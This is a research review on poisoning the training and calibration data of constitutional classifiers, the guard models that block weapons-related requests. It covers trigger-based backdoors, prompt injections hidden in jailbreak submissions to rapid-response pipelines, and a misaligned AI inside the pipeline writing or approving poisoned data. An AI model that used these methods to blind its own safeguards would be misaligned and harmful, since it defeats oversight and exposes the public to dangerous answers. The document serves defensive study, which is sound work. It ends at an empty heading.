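# Data poisoning of constitutional classifiers: how it works and how it could be detected

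## What constitutional classifiers are and how training data can be poisoned

A constitutional classifier is a language model trained to recognise content that a written set of rules, the constitution, forbids. It runs alongside the larger model that people talk to, and blocks dangerous requests to that model and dangerous answers from it. Classifiers that do this job are called guard models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the constitutional kind in 2025, mainly to stop its models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a model learns from. Someone who poisons a guard model's examples can make it worse at its job in general or, more usefully for an attacker, make it fail only on the attacker's own requests.

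### From a constitution to a training set

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original procedure, which starts with two lists in ordinary English, one of forbidden content and one of permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier refuses far too much. To move the boundary between forbidden and permitted content, a developer edits the lists and runs the remaining steps again.

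Next, a language model writes the examples. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. It writes queries that span both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model discards any refusals. Labeling takes little effort because a query written for a forbidden category is labeled harmful without anyone having to read it first.

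The examples in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) come from a similar pipeline. It extracts the rules from a constitution and generates dangerous and benign queries for each, varying the speaker's expertise, the tone and the kind of information sought. Some of the benign queries are deliberately full of pathogen names and laboratory terms, so that the classifier does not learn to treat jargon as a sign of bad intent. The last step removes near-duplicates.

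The next step, augmentation, multiplies the examples by changing their form but not their meaning. Programs translate them, paraphrase them, or wrap them in known jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and each copy keeps the label of its original. Sharma and colleagues also automate red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful content past the safeguards, by giving a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and having it write new ones around the forbidden queries. Finally, they add a pool of harmless text collected from outside contractors, not from users' conversations.

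The result is the fine-tuning set, a collection D of pairs (x, y) in which x is a text and y is its label. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model until its output on each x matches y. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Claude, while Bowers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model with public weights, on up to about 33,000 examples. More data and more kinds of augmentation generally made Sharma and colleagues' classifiers harder to fool, so developers have good reason to make D much larger than anyone could read.

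### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A trained classifier gives each text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the system flags x when s(x) is above τ. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that are not. Raising τ lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

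Developers tend to set τ by limiting how often the classifier flags harmless queries. Bowers and colleagues set it so that the classifier flagged 1% of roughly 5,000 benign biology queries. Sharma and colleagues had two classifiers, so they searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

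A badly placed threshold can make a classifier refuse far too much traffic. Outside red-teamers tested a prototype by Sharma and colleagues for more than 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with a longer permitted list and recalibrated thresholds, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

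Because the developer chooses the false positive rate when calibrating the classifier, that rate is very weak evidence of whether the training data were poisoned. If the developer sets τ to give a 1% false positive rate on some collection of benign queries, a clean classifier and a poisoned one will both show 1% on that collection.

### From two classifiers to a cascade

The 2025 design used an input classifier to check the user's request and a separate output classifier to check the model's answer. The output classifier produced a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) while the model was still writing, and cut the answer off once a score crossed the threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict the label of the whole text from the partial text up to each token. A single label, even a false one, therefore affects the score at many positions.

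*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) identified two ways around that arrangement. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, such as computer code, and have the model piece it together. Or the attacker could have the model answer in agreed substitute terms, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. That is about half the rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable estimate, and the two systems were guarding different Claude models.

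The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, and the rest of the paper is largely about getting that cost down. Cunningham and colleagues arranged the classifiers in a cascade: a cheap first stage scores all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to an expensive second stage. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers which that model computes anyway as it writes. With ψ for the activations at one token, W for a set of learned weights and b for a learned constant, the probe's score is

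s = σ(W·ψ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This takes so little arithmetic that its cost is close to zero. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two raw scores (before σ) with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system silently on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. They compare this with the 0.38% figure from the 2025 paper, but that comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Their rebuilt version of the two-classifier system refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without probes refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The reduction in computation is a clearer gain, since the final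 system uses roughly 40 times less than the single exchange classifier. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability.

Anthropic has kept changing its classifiers since then. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company rolled out an upgraded filtering system earlier in 2026, before launching Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August revision in which staff rewrote the constitution over several weeks, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. An October update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap refers to three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons in bug bounties that ran from April to September. Help Net Security's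 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 and, by Anthropic's account, equally robust safeguards.

These accounts leave unclear whether the architecture changed along with the data. The January 2026 paper appears to describe the latest detailed design in public, and the classifiers now running may well differ from it. The August revision shows that a live classifier can get a new training set within weeks, so the data need checking at every retraining.

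*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer of a different kind, in use since June, that instructs Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each answer. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. It only marks conversations for later review. Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for blocking, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes.

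### What a poisoner might want

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to make the trained classifier err in a way the attacker wants. The attacker could aim for at least three kinds of error, which differ considerably in how easily a developer would notice them.

The crudest form of poisoning causes a broad loss of accuracy. An attacker who flips labels at random makes the classifier worse at everything, but this takes many poisoned examples because correct examples outnumber the false ones. The damage also shows up on any decent test set, and a developer who sees a bad classifier will not deploy it. The attack might delay a company by some weeks, but it does not get anyone a dangerous answer.

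An attacker might instead want the classifier to block a chosen kind of harmless query. Suppose someone adds innocent questions about vaccine storage to the training data and labels them harmful. The classifier then blocks people who ask about vaccine storage, and the attack can also raise the threshold τ. Imagine that the developer calibrates τ on 5,000 benign queries and allows 50 false positives. If 25 of the queries concern vaccine storage and now score close to 1, they use up half the allowance. The developer has to raise τ until only 25 other queries exceed it, and the classifier will then miss some harmful content that it would have caught at the lower threshold.

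Users notice false alarms and complain about them, which helps with detecting poisoning, but an unpoisoned classifier can produce the same complaints. Understanding AI found that, at launch, Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Nothing suggests that anyone had poisoned the classifier. Anthropic had made its biology filter very broad on purpose.

The remaining aim of poisoning is to install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. A guard model with a backdoor fails to flag harmful content that contains the trigger. Nobody reports the error, because only the attacker sees it.

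### The simplest backdoor

Take k harmful texts x₁, …, xₖ, insert the trigger t into each, and label them all harmless. The training set D becomes

D′ = D ∪ {(x₁ + t, harmless), …, (xₖ + t, harmless)}.

Nothing else has to change. Bowers and colleagues built their poisoned sets in this way, and a few dozen such examples were enough.

The trigger makes this small addition effective. Without it, k harmful texts with the wrong label would contradict thousands of similar, correctly labelled texts, and would mostly act as noise in training. The trigger gives the mislabelled texts a shared feature that appears nowhere else in D. The classifier can then fit both groups by learning to flag harmful content unless t is present, an exception that no correctly labelled example contradicts.

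The table below works through the four possible cases with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Input | Correct result | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no trigger | pass | 0.02, pass | 0.02, pass |
| Harmless, with trigger | pass | 0.04, pass | 0.01, pass |
| Harmful, no trigger | flag | 0.97, flag | 0.96, flag |
| Harmful, with trigger | flag | 0.97, flag | 0.03, pass |

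The two classifiers differ only in the last row. Real cases can be a little less clear, because the trigger that Bowers and colleagues chose resembles a prompt injection, which is text in a model's input made to look like an instruction to the model. A clean classifier trained against prompt injections might flag a harmless question that contained the trigger.

Two measurements correspond to the two harmful rows. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test inputs without the trigger, disguised or not, that the classifier fails to flag. If this rate is low, the classifier is robust. The backdoor success rate is the share of harmful test inputs with the trigger that the classifier fails to flag. A developer can measure the attack success rate at any time, but measuring the backdoor success rate requires the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to share. If the trigger t is a long,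 arbitrary phrase, a test set of realistic size will not contain it, so the average results will be close to those of a clean classifier unless the poison has also made the classifier worse at handling ordinary attacks.

### Why one silent exception matters

A guard model is meant to stop a small number of people from getting a small number of answers, so its average performance over all traffic is a poor measure of whether it works. An attacker can exploit this with a backdoor that makes the model allow those answers for one party while still blocking them for the public and for red-teamers.

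It also spares that party most of the work of an ordinary jailbreak. A red-teamer took about 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability in the January 2026 system. Disguising a question also tends to make the guarded model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions plainly, it got 74.2% right, but it got only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and garbled the answer. Someone with a working trigger can ask in plain language and should get the model's full ability. This advantage may be shrinking, since Anthropic says its automated red-teaming now matches or beats the best human submissions within 24 to 48 hours. But defenders can find such attacks through their own red-teaming, which probably wouldn't uncover a secret trigger.

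Poisoning the classifier differs from poisoning the language model it guards. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the guarded model, that model may answer questions it should refuse, but a clean classifier still scores the exchange and can block it. A backdoor in the classifier leaves the guarded model unchanged, so the model may still refuse.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection the classifiers add. They collected jailbreaks for chemical-weapons questions and kept those that worked on a model without refusal training. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. Newer models may refuse more on their own. Based on these figures, though, an attacker who can stop the classifiers from flagging a jailbreak needs only one that is already in circulation.

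The two targets overlap. A constitutional classifier is itself a language model that was trained extensively before fine-tuning, and it could in principle inherit a backdoor from that earlier training, a possibility that Bowers and colleagues leave to later work. The probes in the 2026 design take their input from inside the guarded model, so a change to that model can alter the probes' input even if nobody tampers with the classifier's own training data.

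## Where malicious data can enter the training set

Many people and programs handle a constitutional classifier's training data before training begins, and any of them could add poison. Poison added early tends to spread, because later steps translate, paraphrase and otherwise copy it. If it is added late, it doesn't multiply, but it has fewer filters to get past.

### The constitution

Anyone who can edit the constitution can alter thousands of training examples by changing one sentence. If an attacker adds a subject to the permitted list, the pipeline produces examples that teach the classifier to allow content on that subject. The labels on these examples all agree with the edited constitution, so checking them against it would reveal no errors.

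Editing the constitution is a clumsy way to attack, though. The constitution is far shorter than the training set, and a reviewer can compare it line by line with the last approved version. An edit that permits a subject permits it for everybody, including red-teamers, who would probably notice.

A small edit to the rules on borderline uses would be harder to spot. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the threats that concern the company. Experts can reasonably disagree about how to word these rules, so a malicious expert could pass off a harmful edit as an honest judgment. In the pipeline that Bowers and colleagues used, a language model extracts the individual rules from the constitution. A malicious model could distort those rules even if nobody had tampered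 with the constitution itself.

### The models behind the data

The generating model determines what each example contains. If it writes a harmful query when the developer asked for a harmless one, the query enters the training set labeled "harmless" without anyone changing a label. The filter for refusals would not catch such a query, but there may be other checks, since Sharma and colleagues withhold some details of their system for security.

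For automated red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues produce long attacks by having a model write a template and then using further calls to the model to fill it in. One poisoned template could therefore end up in many examples.

The model that the developer fine-tunes into a classifier could also carry a backdoor from its earlier training. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned each into a command-line agent using only clean data. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The attack still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

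Zhang's models were agents, so it is unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that produces a classifier. A developer who downloads a base model also has to trust whoever trained it and whoever hosts it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that coding agents face this supply-chain risk from both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

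### Bought and public text

The contractors who supplied Sharma and colleagues' pool of harmless text could add text directly to the training set. Because everything in the pool is labeled harmless, a contractor who added a harmful text containing a trigger would create the simplest kind of poisoned example.

Public datasets give strangers a similar opportunity, through calibration as well as training. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat to calibrate their classifiers, setting thresholds at which a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. If an attacker planted harmful conversations in a calibration set, a good classifier would flag them, and they would raise the threshold as the vaccine questions did in the earlier example. This would work even if the training data were clean, so the calibration set needs as much protection as the training set.

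### Labels and storage

Someone with write access to the finished training set can skip all of these steps. After the filters have run, this person can add complete examples or change a label without changing the text. The insider experiment by Bowers and colleagues models this kind of access.

An insider could instead tamper with the code around the classifier, for example by making it ignore any query that contains a certain string. Bowers and colleagues think poisoning may be more attractive, because a false label is subtle and a company may have no standard procedure for reviewing data. The code can also fail by accident. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak. A developer who suspects a backdoor should therefore check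 the code as well as the data.

Security measures against theft may do little to prevent tampering. Anthropic's 2025 account of its security concentrates on stopping attackers from stealing model weights, and one of its main measures limits how much data can leave its systems. This limit hinders thieves because the weights are an enormous file, but a poisoner only has to add a few dozen short texts to a file that stays inside the company. Anthropic notes that its wider security programme covers more than weights. A later section discusses rules on who may change the data.

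### Updates after deployment

Developers keep adding data after a classifier goes live, and much of it comes from people who are trying to defeat the classifier. Anthropic learns of new jailbreaks from a bug bounty, from monitoring its own traffic, and from vendors who watch public forums and black markets.

A developer can use these jailbreaks for rapid response, a method Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. A language model writes variations on each observed jailbreak, a step called proliferation. The developer labels the variations harmful, adds them to the training set and retrains the classifier, which should recognise similar attacks afterwards.

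Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split in half by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deployment could take days.

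That speed is valuable when a jailbreak is circulating, but it leaves little time for anyone to read the new examples. Anthropic discusses the extra false positives that rapid response causes and the likelihood that some new jailbreaks will need a different defence, but not the possibility that somebody could submit a poisoned jailbreak.

Malicious data could also enter through complaints about false positives. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would use such feedback to refine its classifiers, but did not say whether it would train on the blocked requests themselves. If a developer trained on these requests without checking them, a user could report a harmful request as wrongly blocked and get it into the training set labeled as harmless.

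### Three attackers compared

The table below compares what an employee, a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with its developer's) and an outsider could change. It is inferred from the published pipelines, and actual permissions will vary between companies.

| Entry point | Employee | AI system in the pipeline | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Can edit it, with permission | Can distort the rules it extracts | No access |
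| Generated examples | Can change the instructions to the model | Writes them | No access |
| Bought or public text | Can choose or alter the sources | Can alter text that it processes | Can write some of it |
| Labels | Can change them | Can write text that doesn't fit the label | No direct control |
| Stored training set | Can edit it, with write access | Can edit it, with write access | No access without a break-in |
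| Later updates | Can add or select jailbreaks | Writes the variations | Can supply jailbreaks |

An employee has the advantage of knowing which tests the classifier must pass, how colleagues review the data, and when the next retraining is due. Many employees will have access to only one or two of these entry points, but one may be enough.

An AI system's ability to poison training data depends heavily on how the developer uses it. A model that writes one example per call may know nothing about the rest of the dataset, and separate calls would have to settle on the same trigger. An AI agent that can read and edit the whole dataset is in much the same position as an employee. Bowers and colleagues name a misaligned AI as a possible attacker, but in their experiments they planted the poison themselves. AI systems can also act as reviewers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help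 review routine code changes, and if a company let one model both write and approve training data, the approval would offer little protection.

The outsider knows the least, because they can't see the other training examples and aren't told whether the developer used their text. But if they planted a backdoor, they can check whether it worked by trying the trigger on the public product after each update.

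### How an outsider can poison an update

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the best evidence on outsiders. It shows that an attacker could poison a guard model just by submitting jailbreaks to a rapid-response pipeline. Like Bowers and colleagues, the team attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. Neither team reports a real poisoning attack on a deployed guard model, and neither do Anthropic's two reports from 2025. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since a working backdoor prompts no complaints and a company that found one might not disclose it.

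The attacker in *Rapid Poison* hides a prompt injection inside a jailbreak. When the generating model reads the jailbreak to write variations on it, the injection makes the model write texts the attacker wants. The pipeline labels all output from this step as harmful. The attacker therefore cannot control the labels or affect the harmless half of the data, but can still decide what some of the "harmful" examples look like.

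Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak does not stop the attack. A judge model rated 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. It classified about 88% of the poisoned submissions as still pursuing the original harmful aim, compared with 89% of ordinary ones.

The classifier was Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta with 12 billion parameters, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed). The training set contained 6,000 examples. Half were harmless conversations from WildChat, and the other half were variations on jailbreaks from three published methods. Each method supplied 300 jailbreaks, which the generating model expanded into 1,000 variations, so the average number of training examples per jailbreak was

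α = 1000 / 300 ≈ 3.33.

To poison a share p of a training set of N examples, the attacker needs r submissions, where

r = pN / α = (0.01 × 6000) / 3.33 ≈ 18.

Each submission produced three or four training examples, so 18 submissions could produce 54 to 72. Some injections failed, so the actual poisoning rate was at most 1%. Huang and colleagues warn that one submission could expand into hundreds of poisoned examples. Their experiments did not show that much expansion, but a pipeline that wrote more variations per jailbreak would give each submission more influence.

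### Making the classifier block harmless queries

In one set of experiments, Huang and colleagues tried to make the classifier flag harmless queries in a chosen format. With 1% poisoning, the attack targeting multiple-choice questions made it flag every harmless one, and the attack targeting JSON (a common data format) made it flag every harmless question written in JSON. Unpoisoned classifiers flagged almost none of these questions. The attacks had little effect on most other formats, although the multiple-choice attack also made the classifier flag about 22% of plain-text questions.

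Attacks on particular subjects gave more varied results. The false positive rate reached 98% for professional law and 96% for econometrics, but only 47% for high-school biology. It averaged 77.8% across the five targeted subjects and 4.7% across the others. In one experiment that targeted product names, the poisoned classifier flagged 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude. A company could in principle use such an attack against a competitor.

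The attack's effect on ordinary queries in general is less clear. Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate of up to 88% at 1% poisoning in their introduction, but 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning in their comparison across four collections of user queries. Either rate would be obvious before deployment. The narrow attacks are more worrying because a general test set might contain very few of the targeted queries.

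The attack lost most of its effect without prompt injection in the one case where the authors tested this. When they just worked product names into the jailbreaks, 1% poisoning produced false positive rates of only 6% to 9.5%.

### Making the classifier miss harmful queries

Huang and colleagues also used poisoned submissions to plant backdoors. The classifier learned from the poisoned examples to treat a topic as a sign of safety, so it passed harmful queries that mentioned the topic. Unlike the simplest backdoor, this one requires no harmful text labeled "harmless".

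When the trigger was a topic related to AI image generators, the poisoned classifier missed 96% of plainly worded harmful queries that contained the trigger. It missed 98% when the queries instead used a phrase about a different AI tool that had never appeared in training. A defender who found and blocked the original phrase would not have closed the backdoor.

References to Harry Potter also worked as a trigger, although very few of the harmless training conversations mentioned the books. The poisoned classifier missed 87% of plainly worded harmful queries with such references, while a clean control missed 6%. It missed 55% of queries disguised by one of the jailbreaking methods when the theme was worked into the text, but only about 15% when characters' names were just inserted. The classifier seems to have learned to respond more to the topic than to particular words.

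The backdoors were less reliable on other disguised queries. With a short trigger about writing style, the classifier missed 73% of plain harmful queries but none of those written in cipher. A longer version of the trigger raised these rates to 98% and about 41%. An attacker with a working trigger may not need a disguise to get past the classifier but might still need one to get the guarded model to answer.

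To see what had changed inside the classifier, Huang and colleagues compared its activations on unsafe and safe prompts. At each layer ℓ, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe prompts and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction r̂ that points from safe to unsafe. For a new prompt x with activation h(x), the product

h(x) · r̂

shows how strongly that layer represents the prompt as unsafe. Harmful prompts scored high in the later layers, and adding random text of the same length as the trigger made little difference. Adding the trigger itself moved them sharply towards the safe side from about layer 30 onward. The backdoor had therefore changed how the classifier represented the content, and not just its final answer. The authors needed the trigger to measure this, so a defender who doesn't have it can't simply repeat the test.

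The backdoor also works without rapid response. Huang and colleagues put similar examples directly into the training set, again at 1%. Llama Guard 4 then missed 94% to 100% of disguised harmful queries with the trigger and 62% to 63% of plain ones. Direct insertion also planted the backdoor in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier with 86 million parameters. A contractor who supplied only examples of harmful text could therefore attempt the same attack.

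The poisoned examples that cause both the false alarms and the backdoors are essentially harmless texts labeled "harmful". A reviewer who only looks for harmful texts labeled "harmless" would miss them, so a search for label errors has to check for both kinds of mislabeling.

### Two defences against poisoned submissions

Huang and colleagues tested a screening model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that checked each jailbreak for injected instructions before it reached the generating model. The screening model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate was 24.1% for the kind of injection that was hardest to detect.

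Screening at these error rates would slow an attacker down considerably. If 10.3% of poisoned submissions get through, the attacker needs about 175 attempts to insert 18 of them, or about 75 at the higher miss rate. In the first case, the screening model would reject well over a hundred submissions, which should alarm any developer who kept a record of them. False positives would remove little clean data, since a developer who discarded 3.8% of clean jailbreaks would lose about 11 out of 300.

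Attempts to clean correctly flagged jailbreaks deleted the entire text in 35% of cases and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions therefore looks safer than repairing them.

The other defence replaced the generating model. The main experiments had used several versions of Google's Gemini, partly because GPT and Claude models refused to write variations on jailbreaks. For this test, Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. It did not follow the injected instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%.

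This result is impressive, but it comes from a single test. The researchers did not try SecAlign against the backdoor attack, though a model that ignores injected instructions should in principle block both attacks. They also suspect that such a specialised model would write less useful variations than the best general models, which would make rapid response less effective against ordinary jailbreaks.

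Neither defence faced an attacker trying to beat it. Huang and colleagues wrote their injections by hand and kept them fixed, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. They cite several papers in which adaptive attacks defeated SecAlign and various detectors. They also expect automated methods to find injections that work on any generating model, but their experiments don't test this.

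A developer could also check the generated examples before training on them. Huang and colleagues mention this option but don't test it, and they worry that a strict filter would remove unusual but valid variations. It still seems worth trying, because an injection that works on the generating model leaves evidence in the output, such as an innocent question about contract law where there should be a variation on a jailbreak. Huang and colleagues are more doubtful about adding harmless training data, since their attack on general queries worked even though the classifier had trained on harmless conversations from the same source.

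### How far the results apply to constitutional classifiers

Llama Guard 4 is not a constitutional classifier, and *Rapid Poison* used a small training set whose harmful half came from three jailbreaking methods and whose harmless half came from a single public dataset. A constitutional training set covers many more subjects and pairs harmful queries with harmless ones on neighbouring topics. That variety might make it harder to teach the classifier that a topic is safe, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. An attacker would also need more submissions to poison the same 1% of a larger set. With 33,000 examples and the same rate of expansion, the attacker would need 99 submissions instead of 18. The next section discusses whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more.

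Getting submissions accepted could be harder too. Huang and colleagues assumed that the pipeline would take any working jailbreak, and they had hundreds of ready-made ones to modify. Serious jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers are rare and take many hours to find. But in Anthropic's test of rapid response, only 11% of the later prompts succeeded before retraining, so the test appears to have used mostly failed attempts. If the production pipeline also accepts failed attempts, an outsider has a much easier task.

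Anthropic's descriptions of rapid response date from May 2025, before *Rapid Poison* appeared, and it may have changed its pipeline since. It has probably known about the attack for some time, because David Huang, one of the paper's lead authors, lists Anthropic among his affiliations, and before publishing, the team informed the organisations it thought the attack might affect.

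## How few poisoned examples are enough, and whether ordinary tests notice

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. In pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, a typical assumption was 0.1%. If that were right, a developer could dilute any poison by adding clean data, and larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. For example, at the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. An attacker would have to write 260 million of them, or roughly 155,000 documents of the average length used in the experiments described below.

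### A number instead of a share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the backdoor worked if the trigger made the trained model write gibberish too.

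The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Making a model write gibberish is of limited use to an attacker. The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to poisoning a classifier. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, it switched more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

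The number is only nearly constant. For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which B is the share of triggered requests on which the backdoor works, k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the training set:

B = 0.86 · n^(−q), where q = 0.86^k.

To keep B the same as n grows, the attacker has to keep 0.86^k · ln n the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, so 0.86^k has to shrink to 0.6 of its former value. That takes

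ln 0.6 / ln 0.86 ≈ 3.4

more poisoned examples. On this formula, a hundredfold increase in the data costs the attacker three or four extra examples.

The general trend is more reliable than the exact figures because, according to the paper, small changes to the data can produce a different formula. The paper's formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo implies 80% success with fewer than 40 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed at least 50.

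The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and when Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. The near-constant count also applies to poisoned examples scattered at random through the training set; when they were placed at the start of fine-tuning, the clean training that followed removed most of their effect.

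### The experiment on constitutional classifiers

In April 2026, Bowers and colleagues asked whether the same pattern holds for constitutional classifiers. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 8B to recognise user queries about biological harms. After trying several learning rates and training-set sizes, they chose a full set of about 33,000 examples and also trained on random subsets of about 16,500 and 8,000.

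They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned harmful queries to each training set, using the simple method described earlier. They trained three classifiers for every combination, 36 in total, and chose the poisoned examples separately for each run. They trained every classifier to completion. Stopping long runs early would have used less compute, but it would have mixed up the effect of a smaller training set with the effect of unfinished training. They set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

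With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor success rate was close to 100% at all three sizes. The table compares those 32 examples with the number an attacker would have needed if the poisoned share of the data had to stay at 0.4%.

| Training set | Share made up by 32 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed at a constant 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 0.4% | 32 |
| About 16,500 | 0.2% | 66 |
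| About 33,000 | 0.1% | 132 |

The experiment was too coarse to show that the number of poisoned examples needed stays exactly the same as the training set grows. The tested counts double at each step, so the experiment could not have detected an increase from 17 to 32. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are better evidence on this question because they covered a hundredfold range of training-set sizes.

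Poisoning with 32 examples succeeded in all nine runs, but at the usual 95% level that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. This uncertainty would matter to someone trying to estimate the minimum number of examples precisely, but an insider might well accept a 72% chance of success.

### The test on Anthropic's internal classifier

Bowers and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, using an internal Anthropic dataset similar to the one used for the January 2026 classifiers. They trained one classifier with no poisoned examples, one with 32 and one with 128, and used a threshold of 0.5 for all three. They tested each on 100 harmful inputs that contained the trigger and came from a different distribution than the training data. The classifier trained on 32 poisoned examples let 67 of the harmful inputs pass, and the one trained on 128 let all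 100 pass.

A different set of 100 inputs would have given somewhat different results. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives 95% intervals of 57% to 75% for the first classifier and 96% to 100% for the second.

Those intervals account for chance in the choice of test inputs but not in training. A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained four poisoned agents that differed only in their seeds. The four fit their training data almost equally well by the usual measure, but the backdoor worked 23% of the time in one agent and 99.7% in another.

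If Haiku 4.5 varies by a similar amount between runs, a second run with 32 poisoned examples could have produced a much weaker or stronger backdoor. The run with 128 examples shows that a backdoor is possible on Anthropic's own data, but a single run can't establish how often the attack would succeed or the minimum number of poisoned examples it needs.

The 67% figure for Haiku 4.5 is not directly comparable with the Qwen3 8B results, because the poisoned internal training sets also contained extra correctly labelled examples, of a kind that raised the number of poisoned examples needed in the Qwen experiments. It is therefore not evidence that Haiku 4.5 is harder to poison.

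### A toy model of the constant count

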